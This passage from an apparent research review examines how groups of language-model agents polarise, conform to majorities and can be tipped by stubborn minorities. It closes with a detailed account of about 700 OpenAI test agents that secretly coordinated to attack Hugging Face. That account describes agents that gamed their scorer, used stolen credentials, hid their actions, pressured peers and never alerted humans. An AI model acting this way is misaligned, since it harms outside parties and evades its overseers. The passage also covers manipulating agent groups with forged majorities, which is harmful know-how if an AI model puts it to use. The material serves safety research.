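The choice of models also limits the conclusions. All were open-weight, mostly with 20 to 35 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test the larger closed models that companies often use for agents. The results also varied by model. In the exclusion game with 12 agents and true labels, GPT-OSS did not assign higher probability to votes from its own family, though it did prefer votes from its supposed family when the labels were false. The researchers also designed both games, because no existing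 test met their requirements.

### When agents see different evidence

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) produced splits among identical models without labels. A group of agents must identify a hidden flag from a list of 28 countries. Each agent sees only its own sixteenth of the flag and has to learn the rest from the others. In the pairwise version, a program repeatedly picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker names a country and gives a one-sentence reason, and the listener remembers the last eight messages it received.

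The researchers counted a run as a consensus if at least 85% of agents named the same country at the end, and as polarised if at least two countries were each named by 25% or more. In one run with the French flag, 64 copies of GPT-4o split between France and Peru. A fragment with white next to red fits both flags, but one that includes blue rules out Peru. Such splits became more common as groups grew.

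Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split with a simple model. Some agents have a fragment that convinces them of the true country, others have one that convinces them of a rival, and neither kind changes its mind. The remaining agents are unsure and copy what they hear. If they copy both sides equally readily, they divide in the same proportion as the convinced agents. Suppose 20 of 64 agents are convinced of France, 10 are convinced of Peru and 34 are unsure. On average, two thirds of the unsure agents will say France at any moment, so the whole group divides about 43 to 21, or 67% to 33%, which counts as polarised. More talking would not end this split, because the unsure agents would keep hearing and copying both sides.

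Here the convinced agents keep the camps going, while unsure agents hear both sides and can switch back and forth. In bounded confidence models, by contrast, camps last because members of different camps stop listening to each other.

There is good evidence for half of the explanation, that some agents hold out for the true country because of what they have seen. The researchers gave single agents a fragment that fitted only the true country and filled their memory with messages naming another. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to what they had seen, while Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly gave way. But every fragment comes from the true country's flag, so an agent that insists on a rival such as Peru must have a fragment that fits both countries. With fragments like that, GPT-4o tended to follow its messages. The model's reason why some agents hold out for the rival is still an assumption.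 The researchers also chose the model's settings to match the broad pattern of their results, so the match is only weak confirmation.

Pavlova explains the camps differently in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, a press account by Engelland (2026), saying that members of a large group mostly talk to those who already sound like them. That doesn't fit the pairwise game, where the program draws each pair at random from the whole group, so like-minded agents can't seek each other out. However, each agent hears only a small sample of a large group, which could slow the spread of a decisive clue.

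The researchers also tested a broadcast version, in which every agent sees all the current answers, but only with groups of eight. Running it with 64 agents and the same fragments could show whether the split comes from the conflicting evidence, in which case it should persist, or from limits on which answers each agent sees, in which case it should disappear.

### Personality and lasting disagreement

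*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) examined whether the mix of personalities in a group affects how it divides, using 991 simulations of a social network, usually with 100 agents. All agents in a simulation ran on the same model, and prompts gave each one a level for each of five standard personality traits. The agents posted, replied and followed each other for 30 rounds, and every five rounds they privately rated their opinions on political topics from −3 to +3. They had no shared goal, so the study bears on what keeps camps apart rather than on why a team would split.

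Bin Tareaf distinguishes how widely opinions are spread from how little the camps interact, and the two often didn't change together. In a representative run with high neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions, the agents stayed split 51 to 49 on gun control. With high agreeableness, they ended up 98 to 2. Agreeable agents also replied more often, but rarely to opponents. Across all topics, 25 of their 598 replies went to someone on the other side, compared with 72 of 435 in groups with average traits. They still had many opponents to reply to, since the number of opposing pairs had fallen by only about a sixth.

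Groups of agents with nearly identical personalities had a narrower range of views than diverse groups and disagreed less, but their members also replied less often to agents with opposing views. A team of similar agents may therefore look harmonious and still handle its disagreements badly.

The network's feed might have caused these results, because it ranked posts higher if their authors held opinions similar to the reader's. This is a mild form of bounded confidence. Bin Tareaf removed that part of the ranking and repeated ten conditions, and 33 of the 36 effects he compared kept their direction. High neuroticism also widened the spread of opinion in two other kinds of network.

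However, the results depend on the model and the topic. In Qwen2.5-7B, greater personality diversity did not widen the range of opinions. Highly neurotic groups converged on immigration but grew further apart on the other five topics. The measures also compare only opinions, so they don't show whether agents with similar personalities ended up in the same camp.

### Which explanations the experiments exclude

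Each study rules out some causes for the splits it produced, but none of them rules out a cause for every split.

| Experiment | Explanation it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| False family names | The true model family or its writing style as the main cause | Favouritism, or a shortcut for choosing contacts |
| Arbitrary colours | The reputation of the family names | The same two |
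| Flag game with copies of GPT-4o | Labels and differences between models | Conflicting evidence, or hearing too few peers |
| Social network with a neutral feed | A feed that favours similar opinions | Personality, or role-play that the prompt suggests |

None of these experiments directly tests bounded confidence in a team. A direct test would have to measure how far apart two agents' views can be before the agents stop influencing each other, then check whether that distance predicts the camps that form.

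Researchers could also test labels against evidence by running the flag game with coloured labels and giving each colour the same mixture of fragments, so that an agent's colour did not predict what it had seen. If the agents split into camps by colour, they would be putting the label ahead of the evidence. If they split by fragment, labels might matter mainly in games like leader election, where no answer is better than another.

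## When does a majority carry the whole group, and when can a minority hold out?

Most language-model agents tend to adopt the more popular option around them. If this tendency is strong enough for the size of the group, everyone ends up agreeing, sometimes on an option the same agents would have rejected if the group had started evenly split. A minority can still hold out, and even win over the rest, if its members never change their answer, which has helped minorities much more than having the right answer.

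### A choice between two letters

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of agents a choice with no right answer. Half the agents in each group started out supporting option k, and the other half option z. A program then picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and the options they supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. This was repeated until the agents had averaged ten turns each. The agents had no memory, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. Öz's account of a thousand agreeing agents describes this experiment.

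The researchers used letters because models prefer some words, such as "yes" over "no", whatever the other models say. They also swapped the letters at random during a run so that a slight preference for one letter couldn't decide the outcome.

In 20 runs with 50 agents, groups built on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always became unanimous, while groups built on the weaker models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. *Science Advances* published a revised version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, in August 2026.

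### The majority force

Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing the first option is roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the more popular option. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and at a very high β it always joins the majority. The formula fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

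Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat flips some atoms at random. At high temperatures, these flips prevent any overall direction. A strong majority force corresponds to a low temperature, at which most atoms point the same way. The comparison lets researchers reuse existing results from physics, but it doesn't explain why a language model follows a majority.

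Suppose a group starts with 60% of its agents on one option. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all agents choose again at the same time, although in the experiment they took turns. The table shows the expected share of the majority option.

| Majority force β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 77% | 93% |
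| 3 | 60% | 77% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

At β = 0.5, an agent that sees a 60% majority joins it only 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. At β = 3, it joins 77% of the time, so the majority grows. The threshold between shrinking and growing is β = 1.

Unanimity takes a stronger force than that. At β = 1.5, a group of 50 would typically have three or four dissenters at any moment. They wouldn't be a faction, because agents without memory have no position to defend. A dissenter will probably rejoin the majority at its next turn while some other agent leaves it, so the minority persists even though none of its members is holding out.

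How strong the force has to be depends on the size of the group. When almost everyone agrees, an agent still picks the unpopular option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number falls below one when

β > ½ ln N.

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows only with the logarithm of its size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group won't become unanimous in practice.

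### The critical group size

A larger group needs a stronger majority force to reach unanimity, but in most of the models the force weakened as the group grew. Above a critical group size, the force is weaker than required and unanimity becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though they timed only one GPT-4 Turbo run with 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group size they tested.

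A demonstration with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B also showed how large a group of this model can be and still agree. Whenever a group failed to agree in the allotted time, the program divided it by opinion and let each part continue separately. It kept dividing the parts until they were small enough to agree, and a group of 25 did so quickly. Because the program separated the agents, the result does not show them forming factions themselves.

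Counting skill doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo follows majorities and GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't. When asked for the more frequent of two letters in a nearly balanced sequence of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. However, this test used a plain sequence of letters, and a list of names and opinions may be harder to read.

Models with better scores on standard tests generally had larger critical sizes. The trend rests on few models, and at least one case fits it poorly, since GPT-4o is slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo but had a critical size less than a tenth as large. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, a contested estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* urges caution about the comparison, because people coordinate through relationships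 and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

Unanimity is also a strict standard. A model with a constant majority force of 2 would have a critical size of e⁴, or about 55 agents, but by the same formula, groups of any size would settle at about 98% agreement. A group far larger than its critical size could therefore still be united enough to act together against someone.

In newer models, the force may not weaken as groups grow. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured it on three models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500, and found that it stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size. They also changed the questions and the prompt, so the difference from the earlier result may not be due to the models.

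### When conformity outweighs a preference

That study replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Most were political, and six were trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". The nine models had preferences between many of these, so the formula needs a second number, the bias h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The bias works like an extra lead for the favoured option. A bias of 0.1 counts as much as a majority of 55 to 45.

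In one test, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, the groups consistently settled on the first option. When 35 of the 50 started on the second, the outcome varied between runs. When 45 did, nearly every run ended on the second. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running the same model always settled on renewable energy, however few agents supported it at the start.

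The size of the bias, h, can determine whether an initial majority prevails. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the favoured option about 60% of the time, and the group converges on it. But if more than about 60% of the agents start on the other option, their lead outweighs the bias, and the group settles with over 96% on that option. If h is 0.4 instead, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the favoured option 83% of the time, and the group converges on it from any starting split.

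Physicists call a trapped state like the first one metastable, because it can last very long although a more stable state exists. It is possible when β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 the limit is 0.27, which corresponds to an agent that picks its favourite 74% of the time in an even group. At β = 3 the limit is 0.43, and the figure is 93%. A strong tendency to conform can therefore trap even agents with a clear preference.

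By this formula, groups could become trapped on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested this on 20 random pairs per model, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it recovered. Rewording the prompt changed the measurements somewhat, so a pair can be at risk with one wording but not another.

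The researchers describe these groups as individually aligned agents in a collectively misaligned state, which claims more than the experiment supports. They define misalignment by what the group would choose from an even start, and a choice between pizza and pasta involves no human value. They also say that each agent would pass a standard safety evaluation alone, but they report no such evaluations. Models with a reasoning setting answered with it off or at its minimum. The study is good evidence that agents give up a preference when most of their peers hold the opposite one, but it doesn't show whether they would give up a safety rule as easily.

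*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) attributes the trapped states to early interactions that created a false majority. In the main tests, however, the researchers set up that majority themselves, so the groups did not become trapped on their own.

### Tipping points and the way back

Stubborn agents can change a group's position, and the change sometimes lasts after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to a group of 50 ordinary agents, let the group adjust and then removed them. In the test on gender and sex, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the side it had disfavoured, and it stayed there after they left. In the test on renewable energy, the group's preference for renewables returned once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

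Under the theory, about 15 stubborn agents would tip 50 ordinary agents to the disfavoured option in the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1. With fewer, most of the 50 would keep their favourite. Once the group has tipped, removing the 15 changes little, because each ordinary agent now sees most of the other ordinary agents choosing the disfavoured option. For pairs with a weak enough bias, De Marzo and colleagues report thresholds below 10%.

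The shift they call irreversible doesn't undo itself, but it can be reversed. In the same example, about six stubborn agents on the favoured side would tip the group back, fewer than before because the bias now helps them. The researchers saw such reversals when they moved step by step from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other and back. The groups flipped in both directions, but at different points. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. An operator who finds a group in a trapped state would have to push it back, because expelling the attackers isn't enough.

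De Marzo and colleagues point out that a forged list of peers should have the same effect as attacking agents, because an ordinary agent responds to the opinions it is shown. A small group that posts far more than the others could also pass for a majority.

### Conventions among agents that meet in pairs

In real systems, an agent rarely sees everyone's position at once. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested agents with a much narrower view. A program paired agents at random for a naming game in which both chose a letter at the same time. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. It remembered its last five games but was never told in the prompt that it belonged to a group.

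Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter even with ten to choose from, and did so within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 agreed too. The groups reached agreement because each agent tried to match its next partner, although nobody rewarded agreement across the group.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when the agents had no preference at first. Llama 3.1 70B agents choosing between Q and M picked M 51% of the time in their first game, indistinguishable from chance, but their groups tended to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model used its memory. After an agent had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. For an unbiased agent, the two rates would be equal. By the third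 game the agents favoured M, so later partners met M more often, and it eventually became the convention.

The researchers then tried to overturn conventions with a committed minority, whose members always used the other letter. They began with groups in which every agent remembered only successful games with the established letter. Everyone switched if the share of committed agents was above a critical level; otherwise, the group settled into a mixture of the two letters.

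The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B, which is a majority. When the convention was a letter the group tended to choose anyway, it withstood much larger minorities than when it was a letter the group tended to avoid. Llama 3.1 70B groups dropped the less favoured letter without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%.

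The range probably overstates the differences between models. Llama 3 70B agents remembered three games and the others five, and a convention should be easier to overturn when agents remember fewer successes with it. For the other models, a minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### How group size changes the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to study group size. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every state, then simulated groups from these stored probabilities. This takes so little computation that they could simulate up to a million agents, according to a university statement by Quadir.

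They chose eleven pairs of words with social meaning and compared an agent's first choice, before it had any memory, with the convention its group adopted. In groups of 24, interaction could do three different things to a preference:

- It amplified one for "Mexican" over "American".
- It created one for "African" over "White" in agents that began neutral.
- It overturned one for "straight" over "gay", so that most groups settled on "gay".

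With Llama 3.1, the last of these happened only in groups of six or more. Groups on two of the four models settled on "her" and groups on the other two settled on "his", even though agents on all four had nearly the same initial tendency between the two words.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and practically 100% with a thousand. In a small group, a few chance matches can put either word ahead, and that word then fills most agents' memories before the other can catch up. Chance averages out in a large group, so even a slight tendency in how the model responds to its history decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

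Memory and a looser standard of agreement help explain why this result differs from the finding that large groups fail to agree. Agents without memory make a fresh choice each time, so a large group nearly always contains at least one dissenter. Agents that remember successful matches have a reason to repeat them, so dissenters become rare. Flint and colleagues also counted a group as agreed once 98% of its recent games had produced a match, rather than requiring unanimity. Even so, large Llama groups never settled on a word for two of the pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

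Flint and colleagues specify that their "misalignment" means only a gap between what agents choose at first and what the group adopts. A test with five agents would have missed the reversal that appears with six, and an operator who tested only one copy of a model would have missed all of these effects except the starting preference.

### When the minority is right

None of these games had a correct answer. Anthropic used a "hidden profile" test, a design from research on human groups, to see what happens when a few members know something decisive. The facts all the agents share favour the wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are spread among individual agents.

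Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same two points in Ana's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's. Each agent therefore starts out preferring Ana, although together they know four points for Ben and only two for Ana. They will switch to Ben only if they share what the others don't know and take it into account.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which groups of four agents discussed choices such as hiring, investments and property, then voted. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had trouble combining the facts, not judging them.

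If four agents each chose by coin toss, at least three would pick the better option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. A group that scores 17% does worse than chance, presumably because the facts its members share lead them to the wrong answer.

According to Anthropic, human groups fail in the same way, because members never mention the facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Anthropic doesn't report which was more common among its agents, and the remedy would depend on it. An operator could make each agent list its facts before any of them states a preference, which could help if agents keep quiet but not much if they speak up and the others ignore them.

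Agents may also give in when they can see the answer themselves. Dolan describes a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that adapts the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. Alone, the models were always right. When the prompt said that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, and did so more often if the group was made up of "scientists" or "judges" than "kids" or "chatbots". In the flag game, by contrast, several models stuck with a decisive fragment even though every message they received contradicted it. The two results are hard to reconcile without running the same models on both tasks.

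Agents can also trust too little, so making them more stubborn is not an obvious solution. Anthropic tested for this with an agent that had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic argues that raising or lowering an agent's trust would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that an agent can get better at telling whom to believe without becoming more or less trusting overall.

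### From simple choices to deployed agents

De Marzo told Dolan that his first experiment had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and that he would expect goals or rewards to make coordination easier. The naming game partly supports this, because its agents could earn points and groups of 200 agreed without seeing each other's positions. But groups with a common goal can still split, as some did along false labels, or agree on the wrong option, as most did in the hidden-profile test.

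The simple experiments should best predict what agents do when the real choice is also arbitrary. Agents that share a codebase have to agree on names, formats and protocols, and several options would work. ScienceAlert describes coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. This is close to what the experiments measured, and the work on committed minorities suggests that one or two persistent agents could sometimes change such a habit.

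These results are a weaker guide to decisions with consequences. A deployed agent has instructions, which would act as a bias in the formula. If the bias is strong enough, no majority can trap the group. Nobody has measured how strong it is for a rule such as "do not attack outside systems". Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face cited their peers as a reason to join, so peers can matter even when the harm is real. But a few such remarks aren't enough to estimate how large a majority it takes.

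Mixing models from different companies might not help much either. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models lean the same way on most of the 100 pairs tested, although models from the same family agree more closely. The members of a mixed group would therefore share many preferences. All nine models also conformed to some degree.

Researchers could measure the missing numbers with their existing method. They would give an agent a real task and a rule against some harmful shortcut, let it reason as usual, and show it logs in which 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its peers have taken the shortcut. If the agent refuses at every percentage, its instructions outweigh the majority. If it starts taking the shortcut at some percentage, that gives a first estimate of what share of agents an attacker would need to compromise. Repeating the test with a few messages instead of a full log would show whether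 a small, vocal minority can pass for the majority.

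## How did about 700 OpenAI agents come to attack Hugging Face together?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. Most were stuck on exercises they couldn't solve and were already looking for ways to cheat, which largely explains how they found each other. It is harder to say why nearly all the agents present joined in, because their training, the example of other agents and each agent's pursuit of a passing score all encouraged them to.

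Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. Three outside researchers wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, which tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), accompanied by a longer technical report.

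### How isolated agents found each other

The agents began leaving each other messages during training. OpenAI's technical report dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a request on an internal server that agents installed software from. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May.

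On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the server as a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand what the messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July.

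The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In some exercises the flaw can't lead to the flag, though the designers didn't intend this. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and some could run for days.

Late on 8 July, an agent that went by PHASEONE10841 concluded that its exercise was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents on the server and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. METR found that other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, which PHASEONE10841 didn't know about. So the agents would probably have started talking even without PHASEONE10841.

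Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

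### Coordinators, holds and signatures

On the morning of 9 July, a second agent with the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 found the board. The second agent had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 gave it all of its notes. This successor divided the search for a way to cheat into projects and assigned them to other agents. METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

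The agents that took on this work often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that led back to the successor. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even at 17%, assignments that began with an agent nobody had appointed would have reached a large share of the group.

The agents also developed rules for things they shared. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to wait and used a VETO to block a proposal, and only an item's "owner" was supposed to change it. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner, agent B, was silent. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

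Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. The agents also had no way to enforce a hold, so it worked only if others chose to respect it. One agent discovered that someone had overwritten its files despite a hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. During the attack, agents complained that one participant kept blocking their queue and, in a message quoted by OpenAI, wrote that it had "ignored our pause requests".

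The board also let anyone post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages. Each published a public key and signed with the matching secret key, so readers could check that the same agent had written every message under that name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. But a signature couldn't show that the first agent to claim a name was entitled to it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

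Agents sometimes developed these conventions independently. One created a personal mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. METR believes it didn't know of the first mailbox. A third agent's mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and a fourth agent then inspected it and copied the pattern. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, so several agents with the same problem could easily arrive at the same solution.

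### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments would probably make the agent that ran them fail its exercise. The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a test and promised to report back, but was not heard from again. The others posted warnings not to repeat the test.

Recruiters sometimes pressed other agents hard. One agent promised to run a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent said it didn't want to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. METR could not confirm whether it ran the test.

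This looks like altruism, but for many volunteers the sacrifice was small. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing if it refuses, and its test would add an expected G passes among the other agents. If it gives another agent's pass a weight w compared with its own, it volunteers when

wG > p.

In an invented case with 300 other agents, a 10% chance that the test works, and a gain of 5 percentage points for each agent if it does, G = 300 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.5. An agent with only a 1% chance of passing volunteers if w is above 0.007, so it needs hardly any concern for others. An agent with a 50% chance of passing volunteers only if w is above 1/3.

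Many of the real volunteers believed their chances were close to zero, because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Even an agent with a very large budget left described its "own utility" as "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which had more to lose, had first proposed one kind of experiment but called off its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its score too high.

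METR did not notice agents free-riding, which would mean using the results of shared work while leaving the work to others. Explicit trades were rare, and most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return. This sharing is stronger evidence that agents were willing to help than the sacrifices are, because posting a discovery took some effort and usually didn't improve the agent's own score.

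### The turn to Hugging Face

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of a model's attempts at similar exercises, and asked whether anyone on the board had access. The next day an agent called 38148c posted working credentials, and early on 11 July it found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. The agents then combined leaked credentials with previously unknown software flaws to get further in, and some tried to disguise what they were doing.

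Once 38148c's method worked, the share of agents on the board who were involved rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained much deeper access and began to direct others. By then, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

The 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, but many of the 1,200 had stopped running before the attack or arrived after its peak. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. This second figure better measures how agents responded when they had the chance.

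At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, ending the attack.

### An investigation that relied on one of the attackers

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This was too much to read in that time, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% or so of the attackers.

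METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had sent malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent reviewing the case suggested that the first analysis might have exaggerated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the action. METR found no specific lie, but isn't confident that it would have caught one.

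The records also have gaps, and METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI set the period under review, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment apart from free use of the model, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions.

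These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from the server's files, and METR could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, but a modest error would hardly change the overall account. Claims about motives are less certain. So are claims that something never happened, because a single missed transcript could disprove such a claim.

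### Why the agents joined

GPT-5.6 Sol examined the motives of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. It could assign several reasons to each agent.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
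| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The agents averaged between three and four reasons each, so the table doesn't show which one was decisive. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail.

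OpenAI says a main reason for the attack was to search for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The difference matters less than it seems, because an agent could look through the same records for both. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, for example, hoped that old logs might contain something new, and noted that with its large budget it could help a "broader ecosystem".

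Only 21 agents mentioned helping others, although METR describes a general inclination to help. Most agents may have joined for their own benefit, or sharing may have become so routine that they didn't give it as a reason.

### The agents that objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. Few acted on these doubts. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and then continued the attack.

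METR describes one agent that refused to take part after seeing that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face. A second agent decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI says that "some agents" walked away, and quotes two that called the activity unethical or said that they should not do it. It also says that some took destructive action to stop private data from being transferred. Neither account gives the total number of agents that refused. Over 90% of the established members joined, so refusals can't have been common among them, and some of those that didn't join may have been busy with something else.

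One veto did work. An agent had found access to someone's email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to use it. It worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access) and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one obeyed. Its notes name the objector as 38148C, which appears to be the agent that had posted the stolen credentials and found the first way in, so an agent helping to break into a company's systems could evidently still object to deceiving a person.

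None of the agents is known to have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six, less than half a percent, in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few turned to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One saw a private key in some logs and asked on the board for urgent containment.

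### Was this a faction?

The attackers were a coalition, since they coordinated for a shared benefit, and they were colluding, since their coordination harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face. They were not much of a faction, since the agents that objected left one at a time, with no sign that they supported each other or formed a rival group. Agents with the same exercise often worked in small teams, but the published accounts describe quarrels over queues and overwritten files, not conflicts between teams.

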